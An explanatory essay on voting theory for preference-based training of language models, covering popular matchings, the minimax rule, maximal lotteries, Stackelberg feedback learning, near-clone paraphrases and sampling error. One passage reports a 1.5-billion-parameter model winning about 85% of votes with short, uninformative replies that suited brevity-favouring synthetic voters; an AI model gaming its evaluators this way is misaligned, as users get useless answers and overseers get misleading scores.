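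Neither measure singles out an assignment for Dev, Eva and Finn. Every assignment that fills all three jobs loses to some rival by two votes to one, so all six have a margin of 1 and a factor of 2. Huang and Kavitha, in *Near-popular matchings in the Roommates problem*, note that if n applicants rank n jobs alike, every assignment that fills the jobs has a factor of n − 1, so even the least-unpopular one loses heavily when n is large. But when people choose each other as roommates and both partners vote, there is always a matching whose factor grows much more slowly, no faster than the logarithm of the number of people.

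### Measuring unpopularity is easy, minimising it is hard

To find an assignment's factor, McCutchen takes each job in turn and imagines that its holder leaves and has no job. Someone who prefers that job moves into it, someone else moves into the job this person left, and so on. The job's "pressure" is the largest number of people who can move up in such a chain. Suppose Dev has Job 1, Eva has Job 2 and Finn has Job 3. If Dev leaves, Eva can move up to Job 1 and Finn to Job 2, so Job 1 has a pressure of 2.

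The highest pressure equals the unpopularity factor because any rival can be split into separate chains, each with one loser, and at least one chain has at least as many winners per loser as the whole rival. The factor is therefore a whole number unless it is infinite. A shortest-path algorithm finds the pressures quickly. It runs on a graph with an arrow from each job to every job its holder likes at least as much, with length −1 for an improvement and 0 for indifference. The shortest path into a job is then the chain with the most improvements.

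The unpopularity margin needs a different calculation because several chains can add to it. McCutchen treats an assignment as a flow, with one unit passing through each person to a job. Each unit has a weight of −1 if the person prefers the new job to their present one, 0 if they like both equally, and 1 if they prefer their present job. The flow with the smallest total weight is the strongest rival, and the unpopularity margin is that total with its sign reversed.

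Finding the assignment with the smallest factor or margin is NP-hard, even if nobody's ranking contains ties. McCutchen proves this by translating a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into job preferences. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three conditions such as "x is true" or "y is false". The task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause has at least one condition satisfied.

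In the translation, each clause becomes three people who share two jobs. Each would prefer another job, which stands for one of the clause's conditions and is free only if that condition holds. If at least one condition holds, two jobs are enough for the people who remain, and the pressure stays at 2. If none holds, three people compete for two jobs and the pressure rises to 3. Other groups of applicants prevent a variable from being true in one clause and false in another. The smallest possible factor is therefore 2 if all the clauses can be satisfied together, and at least 3 if they can't. So even a method that only guarantees a factor less than 1.5 times the smallest would solve 3SAT.

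Small margins are manageable. Kavitha, Király and colleagues (2021), in *The popular assignment problem*, give an algorithm that finds an assignment with a margin of at most k, if one exists, in time proportional to

m^(k+1) · n^(5/2),

where n is the number of applicants and m the total length of their lists. If 100 applicants list ten jobs each, every extra vote of margin multiplies this bound by 1,000. They also prove that the exponent has to grow with k, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

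A mixed popular matching, by contrast, takes only a linear program.

### Assignments with bounded unpopularity

An assignment can have low unpopularity without being provably the best. In *Bounded Unpopularity Matchings*, Huang, Kavitha and colleagues build one in rounds. In each round, every applicant who may still end up without a place adds their favourite open job to their list. The algorithm then places as many applicants as possible and closes the jobs that are filled in every placement of that size. If everyone is placed after k rounds, the unpopularity factor is at most k − 1, and the unpopularity margin is at most a fraction 1 − 2/k of the number of applicants.

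The bound on the factor holds because an applicant can only prefer jobs that closed in an earlier round than their own. Every improvement in a chain leads to an earlier round, so a chain through k rounds has at most k − 1 improvements.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 random problems with 100 applicants, 100 jobs and no ties. None had a popular assignment, but the algorithm finished within three rounds on 943 of them. In those 943, the factor was 2, the lowest possible without a popular assignment because factors are whole numbers. *Quasi-popular Matchings, Optimality, and Extended Formulations* (2019) points out that at a factor of 2, no rival gets more than two thirds of the votes cast.

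The results were much worse when applicants agreed about which jobs were good. In one test, each of 100 applicants listed a random 90% of the jobs in a common order, with occasional ties, and the factors ranged from 31 to 39. A standard alternative, which gives as many people as possible their first choice, then their second, and so on, did worse, with factors from 42 to 56. The algorithm does not show how far its own results were from the best possible.

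### The minimax rule for outputs

When the candidates are outputs, the minimax rule can find its winner in one pass over the table of margins. In the running example with 100 annotators, A's worst defeat is 55–45, C's is 60–40 and B's is 70–30, so the rule picks A. Ten outputs require checking only 45 contests, whereas an assignment problem usually has too many candidates to list.

There is also a limit on how large the minimax output's worst defeat can be. We can start from any output and move repeatedly to the one that beats it most heavily until the path forms a loop. An annotator with a consistent ranking must disagree with at least one defeat in the loop. In a loop of three, the defeats therefore have the support of at most two thirds of annotators on average, so the worst defeat of at least one output is no more than two to one. With m outputs, the same argument limits the minimax output's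 worst defeat to a share (m − 1)/m of the votes, which is 67% for three outputs and 90% for ten. Ten equal groups of annotators whose rankings are rotations of one another reach the 90% limit.

The minimax output is also the one closest to being a Condorcet winner, in the sense that it needs the fewest extra supporters to become one. In the running example, A would need 11 new annotators who rank it first, C would need 21 and B 41. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, show that with three options, a few conditions leave only the minimax winners. Besides equal treatment of voters and options and some technical conditions, they require that

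- a new voter who ranks the winner first cannot make it lose
- adding an option that does not win cannot take victory away from an option that beats it head to head.

The lottery lacks the probabilistic version of the first of these properties. If a 101st annotator ranks the outputs C-B-A, the probability of C falls from 57.1% to 56.5%, even though C is that annotator's favourite. C's probability depends on A's lead over B, and the extra vote reduces that lead.

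### When annotators can abstain

If every annotator must choose, it doesn't matter whether we measure defeats by margin or by factor. When a share s of annotators vote against an output, its margin of defeat is 2s − 1 and its factor is s/(1 − s). Both rise with s, so they rank all defeats in the same order.

In matching, people who get the same job in both assignments abstain, so the two measures can disagree. *Unpopularity Factor in the Marriage and Roommates Problems* (Ruangwises and Itoh, 2018) gives an example with four people choosing roommates. One matching's worst defeat is 1 vote to 0, a margin of 1 but an infinite factor. Another matching's worst defeat is 3 votes to 1, a margin of 2 and a factor of 3.

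The same problem arises with outputs if annotators may say that two are equally good. Suppose X's worst defeat is 10–2, with 88 annotators seeing no difference, and Y's is 55–45. X has the smaller margin (8 votes versus 10), but Y has the smaller factor (1.2 versus 5). Developers could also count only the votes against an output. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, notes that this can change the minimax winner when rankings contain ties or gaps, and prefers margins. *Computational complexity of k-stable matchings* (2023) objects that neither margin nor factor shows how many people would gain from a change. Developers who allow "no preference" as an answer therefore have to decide which kind of defeat to avoid.

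The minimax rule also requires keeping the vote counts. In assignment problems with strict rankings and equal numbers of people and jobs, Brandt and colleagues prove that a list of which assignment wins each contest is enough to work out all the margins, and so the least-unpopular assignments. Swapping two people's jobs produces a tie exactly when they rank those two jobs alike, so almost everything about the rankings can be inferred from the results. This does not carry over to outputs. If a project records only the majority's answer for each pair, A, B and C each have one win and one defeat, and the minimax rule leaves them tied.

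### Choosing an output that loses every contest

The main weakness of the minimax rule appears when there are at least four outputs. Suppose A1, A2 and A3 form a cycle and each of them beats a fourth output, D. The table shows how many of 100 annotators prefer the output in each row to the one in each column:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | D | Worst defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 60 | 40 | 55 | 60–40 |
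| A2 | 40 | – | 60 | 55 | 60–40 |
| A3 | 60 | 40 | – | 55 | 60–40 |
| D | 45 | 45 | 45 | – | 55–45 |

D loses to every other output, but never by much, so the minimax rule picks it. The maximal lottery gives A1, A2 and A3 a probability of one third each and D zero, because that mixture beats D by 55 to 45. With only three outputs, minimax can't pick one that loses to both others. Either one of the other two beats the other and is the Condorcet winner, or they tie and neither has a defeat.

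D's victory also depends on how many versions of its opponent are in the list. If A1 and D were the only outputs, A1 would win by 55 to 45, but D wins once two more outputs that also beat it are added. *Split Cycle* (2020) lists this sensitivity to similar candidates among the rule's failures, along with its ability to choose outside the Smith set. The problem might arise with three replies that give the same advice in different tones, but probably not with three paraphrases, because few people would strongly prefer one paraphrase to another and their defeats by one another would be narrow.

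Darlington accepts that such examples exist but argues that there are good reasons to ignore them, and that every voting system has some. In his several simulations, where people prefer the candidates closest to them on political issues, minimax beat the other voting systems by wide margins. Andrew Myers made minimax the default in his online polling service in 2017, mainly because of an earlier version of Darlington's paper. There is also a case for choosing D. If 55% of annotators rank D last and 45% rank it first, D is the most common favourite, since at most 40% can rank any of the others first.

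Still, it is hard to explain to users why they got an output that loses a majority vote against every other output on the list. A developer can prevent this by removing everything outside the Smith set before applying the rule. In this example, the three remaining outputs then tie, because each loses to one of the others by 60 to 40.

### A leader that commits and a follower that answers

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, by Pásztor and colleagues, trains a language model for a game in which the players move in turn. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves before another. The leader gives an output y. The follower sees y and replies with an output y′ that annotators should prefer. The leader maximises, and the follower minimises, the average of

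P(y preferred to y′) − τ_L · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ_F · KL(ω ‖ ω_ref),

where π is the leader's distribution over outputs, ω the follower's distribution over replies to y, and τ_L and τ_F set the size of each player's KL penalty.

Without the penalties, the leader's best choice is the least-unpopular output. The follower sees the leader's output y and does best by replying with the output that beats y most heavily. The leader therefore picks the y with the largest vote share in its worst contest, as the minimax rule does. A random draw cannot help the leader, because the follower replies after seeing the result. Randomising can help in the game that defines the maximal lottery, because the opponent there knows the probabilities but not the draw.

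Choosing the leader therefore has the same weakness as the rule. In the last example, it would select D, which scores 45% against 40% for each of the others.

The follower's penalty softens this. Its best reply is then a distribution proportional to

ω_ref(y′ given y) · e^(P(y′ preferred to y)/τ_F),

and the leader's score for y is its average vote share against these replies. When τ_F is close to zero, the score approaches the worst-case share of the minimax rule. When τ_F is very large, the replies come from the reference model whatever the votes are, so the score becomes an average share against a fixed mix of rivals, like a Borda score. If the reference model gives all four outputs in the example equal probability, D still scores slightly higher than the others when τ_F is 0.1, but clearly lower when it is 0.2. The best runs in the experiments used a penalty of 0.001, close to the minimax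 end. The leader's own penalty also makes its choice random again, so the method is deterministic only in the limit without penalties.

Other leader-follower methods do not have this link to the minimax rule. In STA-RLHF, for example, the follower is a reward model rather than a second source of outputs, according to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026).

### How the training works and what it achieved

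The algorithm, StackelbergGDA, repeatedly samples an output and a reply, compares them with a preference model, and adjusts the two players in opposite directions. The follower learns faster, so that the leader faces something close to a best reply. In practice, one language model plays both roles. When it acts as the follower, its prompt contains the earlier answer and an instruction to improve it. The average of the players' strategies over training provably approaches the equilibrium when each probability can be adjusted separately, but this guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks.

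Pásztor and colleagues ran their main comparison with synthetic voters. They trained five reward models on HelpSteer2, one for each quality that its annotators rated: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each model cast one vote, and the last two favoured simpler and shorter answers. Majorities among these five voters cycled somewhere among 20 responses on 57% of prompts. The next table compares the leader and follower with Nash-MD-PG, a self-play method for the simultaneous game:

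| Size of the Qwen2.5 model | Leader preferred to Nash-MD-PG | Follower preferred to Nash-MD-PG | Follower preferred to leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% |

The leader is the fairer comparison, because the follower gets a second attempt. In theory, the leader should do no better than tie, since no fixed output beats a maximal lottery on average. Its clear losses with the larger models may come from training rather than this limit. The largest model's leader was still improving when training stopped, and giving the follower more weight tended to weaken the leader. The reported results don't include how heavily the leader's outputs lose to their strongest rivals, so they can't show whether the leader learned to choose the least-unpopular ones.

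High scores did not always mean good answers either. In one run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model won about 85% of votes against the original model by giving short, uninformative replies that asked for more details. These replies suited the voters that favored brevity and simplicity.

The results were stronger for revision. The trained follower improved on answers from every model in the 0.5-billion-parameter comparison, including those it had not trained with, and its versions won between 60% and 80% of votes. Nash-MD-PG won only 49% when asked to improve its own answers. In a larger test, Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with another language model as the judge. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions, the score rose from 67% to 72%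 for the leader but fell to 62% for the follower.

Revision could also help individual users find an answer they like. Suppose three equal groups have the preferences of Ana, Bob and Carla. Two independent draws from the maximal lottery include a given user's favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. A follower that always replies with the output that beats the last one goes round the cycle, so it includes the favourite 67% of the time with two outputs and 100% with three. In this example the gain comes from avoiding repeats, because a lottery that never repeated an output would do equally well.

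### One answer or a draw

A deterministic choice is easier to check than a lottery. Anyone with the table of margins can confirm that A is the minimax output and that its worst defeat is 55–45, and can tell from one response whether the system follows the rule. If the system is instead supposed to draw C with probability 57%, an auditor would need almost 400 responses to estimate that rate to within five percentage points.

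The minimax rule is also more stable than the lottery near some ties. In the running example, it keeps picking A through the preference changes that made the lottery's probability of A jump. But when two outputs have almost equal worst defeats, a small change in preferences can switch its pick.

Whether A or the lottery is harder to beat depends on whether the rival sees the output before answering. A rival that must commit in advance can win 55% of the votes against A by always naming C, but no more than half on average against the lottery. A rival that sees the output first can still win only 55% against A, but it can win 60% on average against the lottery by answering A with C, B with A and C with B. The lottery is therefore the better choice for a comparison with another model that answers independently, while the minimax output, A, is harder to beat for a critic who reads the answer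 and then proposes an improvement.

Showing two outputs avoids the dilemma in a simple cycle. *The Popular Dimension of Matchings* (2025) proves that any job assignment problem has two assignments that together lose to no rival, if each person compares the rival with whichever of the two they prefer. A chat interface can show two answers, although an organiser can carry out only one assignment. If the interface shows A and C in the running example, only the 30 annotators who rank B first would prefer B to both.

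## What goes wrong when the candidates are free text

A developer who wants the best reply to a prompt has far too many possible replies to list, so they sample a few from a model and learn what annotators think of them only after a vote. Someone who assigns jobs, by contrast, starts with a complete list of jobs and every applicant's ranking of them. The linear program for the maximal lottery can be run on any list and any margins, but errors in either can change the result completely.

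### What assignments have and texts lack

The compact linear program for popular mixes needs votes that add up over parts, and no such way of splitting up judgments of whole texts is known. Voting separately on the parts of a reply fails even if each annotator's liking for the whole is the sum of their liking for its parts. The table shows how many points three annotators would give to two changes in a reply:

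| Annotator | New opening | New ending | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Votes in favour | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Two changes to a reply can each win a majority on their own but lose when combined. Margins between whole replies therefore have to come from votes on whole replies, or from a model that predicts those votes.

A developer also can't work out a missing contest from the others, as an organiser of assignments usually can. Brandt and colleagues calculated in 2017 that with three applicants and three jobs, only 194 different tables of margins can occur. There would be about 4.7 trillion if each margin could independently take any whole value from −3 to 3. Even a list of winners is nearly always enough, since Brandt and colleagues report in *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* that with four or more applicants, more than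 99% of the possible patterns of wins fit only one set of rankings. The exceptions resemble the case of Dev, Eva and Finn, where every contest would have the same result if all three moved Job 1 from the top of their lists to the bottom.

In ordinary voting, every pattern of wins and losses can come from some set of rankings, so if annotators have compared 189 of the 190 pairs among 20 replies, the last pair can still go either way. A complete table of margins may not determine the rankings either. If half the annotators rank three replies A-B-C and half rank them C-B-A, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half rank them B-A-C and half C-A-B, although B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of half the annotators in the second.

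In assignment problems, it is also easy to find an option in the Smith set, which contains every option that a maximal lottery can draw. If applicants take turns choosing their favourite remaining job, the result is Pareto-optimal, and Brandt and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal assignment is in the Smith set. This assumes strict rankings and as many jobs as applicants. An output chosen by one annotator may be outside the Smith set, since everyone else may rank it last.

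### A paraphrase that halves the winner's probability

Suppose 200 annotators compare two replies, A and B, and A wins by 101 votes to 99. The maximal lottery chooses A with certainty. Now the developer adds A\*, a paraphrase of A, and the annotators rank all three:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 51 | A\*-A-B |
| 48 | A-A\*-B |
| 51 | B-A\*-A |
| 48 | B-A-A\* |
| 2 | A-B-A\* |

A still beats B by 101 to 99, but B beats A\* by 101 to 99 and A\* beats A by 102 to 98. The margin of A\* over A is e (here 0.02), and the other two margins are e/2 each. By the rule for three-way cycles, the lottery gives A and A\* a probability of 1/4 each and B 1/2. The two versions of A together have lost half their probability because two annotators ranked B between them.

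The probabilities are the same however small e is, so two such annotators would still be enough in a population of 20,000 with the same pattern. If those two had also ranked A\* next to A, above B, then A\* would have beaten both other replies and B would have received zero probability. An exact copy of A would only have shared A's probability.

In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) shows that no deterministic rule that follows the majority when there are only two candidates can avoid this problem. In a version of his proof, 100 annotators rank three outputs X-Y-Z, another 100 rank them Z-Y-X, and one ranks them X-Z-Y. Everyone ranks Y next to Z, and all but one rank X next to Y. If X wins, removing it should make its near-clone Y the winner, but Z beats Y by 101 to 100. If Y or Z wins, removing the winner should make the other one win, but X beats each of them by 101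 to 100.

Delemazure leaves randomised rules to future work and suggests requiring that removing a near-clone change the probabilities only slightly. The same rankings show that maximal lotteries cannot meet this requirement. Neither can any other rule that, given two outputs, always picks the one the majority prefers. Removing X makes Z certain, and removing Y makes X certain. X and Z cannot both have had a probability above one half beforehand, so at least one of these removals raises an output's probability by one half or more.

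Random ballot does meet the requirement. When an output is removed, only the annotators who ranked it first change their favourite, and nearly all of them switch to its near-clone. In the example with 200 annotators, B has a probability of 49.5% with or without A\*. But this stability comes from treating a 101–99 majority as nearly an even split, which maximal lotteries do not do.

### When a near-clone does little harm

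The paraphrase had such a large effect because A's lead over B was smaller than the difference between the two versions of A. If A had beaten B by 10 points, a paraphrase whose margin against B differed by 2 points would also have beaten B. The lottery would then have given all its probability to A and A\*.

Near-clones can also be harmless in a cycle. In the running example with 100 annotators, the lottery gives A 29%, B 14% and C 57%. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase C\* that beats C by 0.02. It beats A by 0.09 (C does so by 0.10) and loses to B by 0.21 (C does so by 0.20). The new lottery gives A 30%, B 13%, C\* 57% and C nothing. Users would hardly notice the change, since C\* is a paraphrase of C. If the original lottery is unique, the combined probability of an output and its near-clone approaches the output's original probability as the two become more alike.

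Even in the bad case, the difference in votes is small. If adding a near-clone changes no margin by more than e, the old lottery loses to no output by more than e on average. The difference for the user can be much larger. If A advises seeing a doctor and B advises waiting a week, adding a paraphrase of A means that a user who would always have received the same advice now gets one of two opposite answers by coin toss.

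Delemazure's data suggest that near-clones are common among statements written by language models. In one dataset, 2,581 groups of five people each ranked four statements that a model had written to express the group's opinion. In 36.5% of the groups, all five people ranked some pair of statements next to each other, compared with 17.3% when rankings are random. When only one of the five separated a pair, removing either statement left the result essentially unchanged in 83% of cases under Ranked Pairs, a deterministic rule that is immune to perfect clones, and in 71% under Borda. These figures don't cover maximal lotteries, and one person in five is a much larger share than two in 200.

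### Remedies for reward models and for lotteries

Reward training is sensitive to near-clones for a different reason. Its scores depend on averages over the sampled rivals. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with standard fitting, adding even an arbitrarily close paraphrase can noticeably change the scores. Their remedy is to give each reply a weight and multiply each comparison's term in the loss by both replies' weights. Replies are points in a space where similar texts are close together, and a reply's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other reply on the list.

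In one example from Procaccia and colleagues, three replies sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square, with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-clone of the third reply at (0.9, 1) splits that reply's weight between the two versions, which get 0.025 and 0.395. Their combined weight rises only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.42, while the other two replies fall to 0.34 and 0.24. The fitted scores rank replies by a weighted Borda score, in which beating several paraphrases of the same answer counts roughly as much as beating one. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-clone barely changes these scores if it is close enough to the original and each annotator values similar replies similarly.

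Halpern and colleagues also tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o mini to write the replies and simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-clones to the data, the topic with the highest average score under standard fitting changed from romance to art, while the weighted scores stayed roughly the same. The test covered only one prompt and used simulated annotators. The proof assumes many votes on every pair, but in practice a reply often appears in only one comparison. They add that the guarantee depends on how the developer measures distance between texts, so somebody still has to decide which replies count as similar.

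The same weights do not fix a maximal lottery. Multiplying each margin by the weights of its two outputs divides each output's probability by its weight and then rescales the probabilities. With weights of 1/4 for A, 1/4 for A\* and 1/2 for B, the lottery in the earlier example would give each reply a probability of one third. B would still be in the support, although it had zero probability before the paraphrase was added.

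When a game has several equilibria, a common way to choose among them is to prefer the most even distribution, but this rewards duplication. If one option appears once and another nine times, an even distribution gives the second option 90% of the probability. Rivest and Shen's method for choosing among tied lotteries has the same flaw. As a remedy, *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) proposes affinity entropy, a measure of evenness that counts options with the same payoffs as one.

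They applied it to a game in which one player chooses a prompt and two others choose language models to answer it, with 17 models and 500 prompts. Adding up to 500 redundant prompts on which the top model did badly lowered that model's rank under Elo, a rating system based on average results, but did not change the equilibrium ranking. The guarantee no longer holds for near-duplicates, though they report that rankings get worse only gradually. The method can help only when there is more than one maximal lottery to choose from, and there is only one for the 200 annotators in the earlier example.

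A developer could also merge paraphrases into a single candidate before computing the lottery. Procaccia and colleagues suggest such grouping for reward models, mainly to get more votes per candidate. In the example, pooling the votes for A and A\* produces a tie with B at 200 votes each. Every lottery between the two answers is then maximal, which reflects how evenly people are divided. But merging requires a similarity cutoff, and a reply near the cutoff could change the result.

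### Votes that misread a close contest

Applicants state their full rankings, whereas a developer estimates margins from a sample of votes. In the running example, C beats A by 55 to 45, and A's probability would jump from about a third to 1 if A beat C instead.

Suppose these figures describe a large population and the developer asks 100 randomly chosen people to compare A and C. A would win in 13.5% of such samples and tie in another 4.8%. If A wins and the other two contests come out correctly, the lottery will choose A every time instead of 29% of the time. The chance that A wrongly wins falls to 2% with 400 votes and to below 0.1% with 1,000. But if C's true lead were only 51 to 49, A would still win about a quarter of the time with 1,000 votes.

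The probabilities vary even when every sample has the right winner. A result of 60–40 for C over A would be only one standard error from the truth. If the other two margins were exact, that result would raise B's probability from 14% to 25% and lower C's from 57% to 50%.

Researchers have worked out how many votes are enough to identify the winner under ordinary voting rules. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (2015) shows that for rules such as plurality with a runoff, the number grows as

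(1/ε²) · log(1/δ),

where ε is the winner's margin of victory as a share of the electorate and δ the accepted chance of error. The number of candidates does not matter for these rules. For any rule that depends only on the share of voters with each ranking, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) gives an upper bound of

(9 · (m!)²/(2ε²)) · ln(2 · m!/δ)

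for m candidates. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 89,000 votes for three candidates and about 10¹⁷ for ten, so the general bound is useless for most lists of outputs. Both results are about finding a winner, not about estimating a lottery's probabilities.

No fixed number of votes can guarantee accurate probabilities for every population, because the contest that decides them may be arbitrarily close. The lottery's performance is much easier to secure. If every estimated margin is within ε of the truth, the lottery computed from the estimates loses to no listed output by more than ε on average. A standard bound on sampling error shows that

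(2/ε²) · ln(m(m − 1)/δ)

votes on each pair are enough for this with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten outputs, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, that is about 1,500 votes per pair. The developer could then be fairly sure that no listed output beats the lottery by more than 55 to 45, but not that the lottery draws the right outputs with the right probabilities.

Many errors in the margins have no effect because lotteries tend to use few outputs. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) examines more than a million preference tables sampled from search-ranking data. Most of the lotteries used one or three outputs, and none used more than five. If a lottery over 20 outputs draws only three of them, 136 of the 190 contests are between outputs it never draws, and those margins do not affect whether it is maximal. However, the developer doesn't know in advance which contests matter. A preference model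 can predict all 190 margins with little compute, but if it consistently underestimates how often people prefer C, repeating the predictions will not correct the error.

Almost every set of margins has only one maximal lottery, but that lottery may change greatly when the margins cross a tie. In assignment problems, by contrast, the preferences are known but the popular mix is rarely unique. In simulations by Brandt and colleagues in which people preferred nearby houses, only 2.7% of problems with seven people and seven houses had a single popular mix. An organiser can therefore often choose a fairer popular mix, whereas a developer who insists on a maximal lottery usually has only one available.

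### Outputs that the model did not produce

A lottery's guarantee covers only the outputs on the list, and the list depends on the model that generated it. In the running example, leaving out any one of the three outputs makes another certain:

| Missing output | Lottery over the other two |
|---|---|
| A | B for certain |
| B | C for certain |
| C | A for certain |

If the model produces replies like C only 10% of the time, a sample of ten replies will contain none 35% of the time. The developer would then always use A, and the votes would not show that a majority prefers something else.

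Halpern and colleagues describe the list as a sample from a much larger space of responses, and say the list's make-up reflects sampling and filtering as much as human preference. The lottery ignores the number of exact copies of an answer, but its result depends on which answers are on the list. If an answer that every annotator prefers to everything on the list turns up in 1% of samples, 20 samples would miss it 82% of the time, and 100 samples would miss it 37% of the time.

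We can calculate the chance that a new reply from the same model beats the lottery. Suppose the model independently produces 21 different replies, the developer computes the lottery from the first 20, and there is only one maximal lottery over those 20 and only one over all 21. If the lottery over all 21 never draws the last reply, it is the same as the developer's lottery, and the last reply does not beat it. If it can draw the last reply, the developer's lottery must lose to that reply, because otherwise there would be two maximal lotteries over all 21. Each of the 21 replies is equally likely to come last, so the chance that a new reply beats the developer's lottery is the average number of replies that the lottery over all 21 can draw, divided by 21.

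In Brandl, Brandt and Stricker's simulations with 21 candidates, the average support was 2.87, which would make the chance about 14%. It can't be less than 1 in 21, or 4.8%, because every lottery draws at least one output. A developer would need at least 99 samples to bring it down to 1%, even if there were always a Condorcet winner.

This calculation doesn't measure how badly the lottery would lose, and it applies only to rivals from the same model. Another model, or a person editing one of the replies, might produce an answer that nearly everyone prefers to every reply on the list, and collecting more votes on the listed replies would not reveal it.

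## What a random draw means when everyone gets the same output

A developer needs a reason to prefer a random draw to a fixed output, even with a complete list of outputs and exact margins. In job assignment, the reason is scarcity. Dev, Eva and Finn all want Job 1, but only one can have it. Any fixed assignment treats people with equal claims differently, but a draw can give them equal chances. Brandt and colleagues (2017) quote W. K. B. Hofstee's view that under scarcity "lottery is the only just procedure", unless we can divide the goods or deny them to everyone.

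A random draw between replies only decides whose preferred reply everyone gets. It doesn't ration the replies, because a model can send the same one to any number of people.

The voters also differ, since applicants live with the job they get, whereas annotators may never use the model. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that annotators may not represent the general population and that each sees only a few responses, yet their answers shape the model's behaviour for everyone. A lottery that no rival beats among annotators could therefore lose among users. Khalaf and colleagues propose a "robust" maximal lottery, which maximises the worst expected result over a range of plausible population mixes. This helps if the developer has misjudged the proportions of the groups, but not if the annotators include nobody from one of them.

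### Fairness before and after the draw

A lottery can be fair beforehand and still have an unfair result. Suppose two people toss a coin for three items. Their chances are equal whether the winner takes all three or only two, but in the second case the loser gets something. Haris Aziz notes that it is easy to make a lottery fair before the draw, but it can be hard to find one whose possible results are all acceptable too. In assignment problems, according to *Minimal Envy and Popular Matchings* (2019), it is hard even to define a fair share after the draw. Dev, Eva and Finn can each have a one-third chance of getting each of three jobs, but one of them will still end up with only the worst job.

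Everyone gets the same output, but people value it differently. In the running example, if the lottery draws C, 60 of the 100 annotators would rather have B. A majority would prefer another output whichever one the lottery draws, as with any choice from a cycle.

In *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) use regret to explain what it means to prefer the lottery that is more likely to give the better result. Someone who chooses this way will less often wish afterwards that they had chosen the other lottery. Like this comparison, the maximal lottery's guarantee covers only alternatives chosen before the draw.

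The annotators' chances are not equal before the draw either:

| Annotators | Ranking | Chance of first choice | Chance of second choice | Chance of last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A-B-C | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| 30 | B-C-A | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| 25 | C-A-B | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 15 | A-C-B | 29% | 57% | 14% |

The 25 annotators who rank C first have the best chances, even though there are two groups of 30. One of those two groups gets its last choice more than half the time. The lottery treats annotators equally only in that each vote counts the same.

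### When probabilities become shares

When the model draws separately for each user, the lottery's percentages are roughly the shares of users who get each output. If a million users ask the same question, about 571,000 get C, 286,000 get A and 143,000 get B. But if the developer draws once and stores the answer, all million users get the result of that draw. One-off decisions, such as the wording of a public statement, also depend on a single draw.

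Dividing the draws among several outputs does not guarantee that more people get what they want, because the model draws without regard to who is asking. If users have the same preferences as the 100 annotators, the lottery gives 31% of them their favourite, while always using A would give 45% theirs. A user who asks twice gets two different answers 57% of the time, and those answers may give opposite advice.

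Repetition helps people more when they face the same conflict many times. Suppose three equal groups of users have the preferences of Ana, Bob and Carla, and each user sends 30 prompts on which the groups disagree in this way. With equal probabilities, a user gets their favourite about 10 times, and usually between 5 and 15. A fixed rule that always sides with one group would give users in that group their favourite all 30 times and the other users theirs never. The developer could also avoid this without randomness by letting the groups take turns.

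### A close split that always goes one way

Repeating the draw does not give a share to an output with probability zero. If 51% of people prefer one of two outputs and 49% prefer the other, the maximal lottery picks the majority's output every time. Random ballot picks the other output 49% of the time. In an experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three of five simulated voters had the same favourite, and a model trained toward the maximal lottery named that favourite with probability close to one.

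If these people are also the users, an average of 51% get their preferred output under the lottery and just over 50% do under random ballot. But under the lottery, the larger group always gets its preferred output and the smaller group never does. Under random ballot, the larger group gets its preferred output 51% of the time and the smaller group 49% of the time. This is a strong argument for random ballot if the same groups disagree on every prompt.

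Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn this into a formal requirement in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. An output's probability must be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. The maximal lottery fails this requirement for any fraction, however small, because it can give zero probability to an output that 49% of people rank first. Kim and colleagues also want to limit what a group can achieve by misreporting its preferences, so that only the whole population could make its favourite certain. The maximal lottery fails this requirement too, because 51% of people can make their shared favourite certain by reporting their preferences honestly.

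Random ballot meets both requirements, but it needs people's first choices, which pairwise votes may not determine, as with the tied replies earlier. The next table shows another population of 100 annotators whose pairwise votes match those in the running example:

| Ranking | Running example | Other population |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 30 | 45 |
| B-C-A | 30 | 15 |
| C-A-B | 25 | 25 |
| A-C-B | 15 | 0 |
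| C-B-A | 0 | 15 |

The maximal lottery is the same for both populations, but C is the favourite of 25 annotators in the first and 40 in the second.

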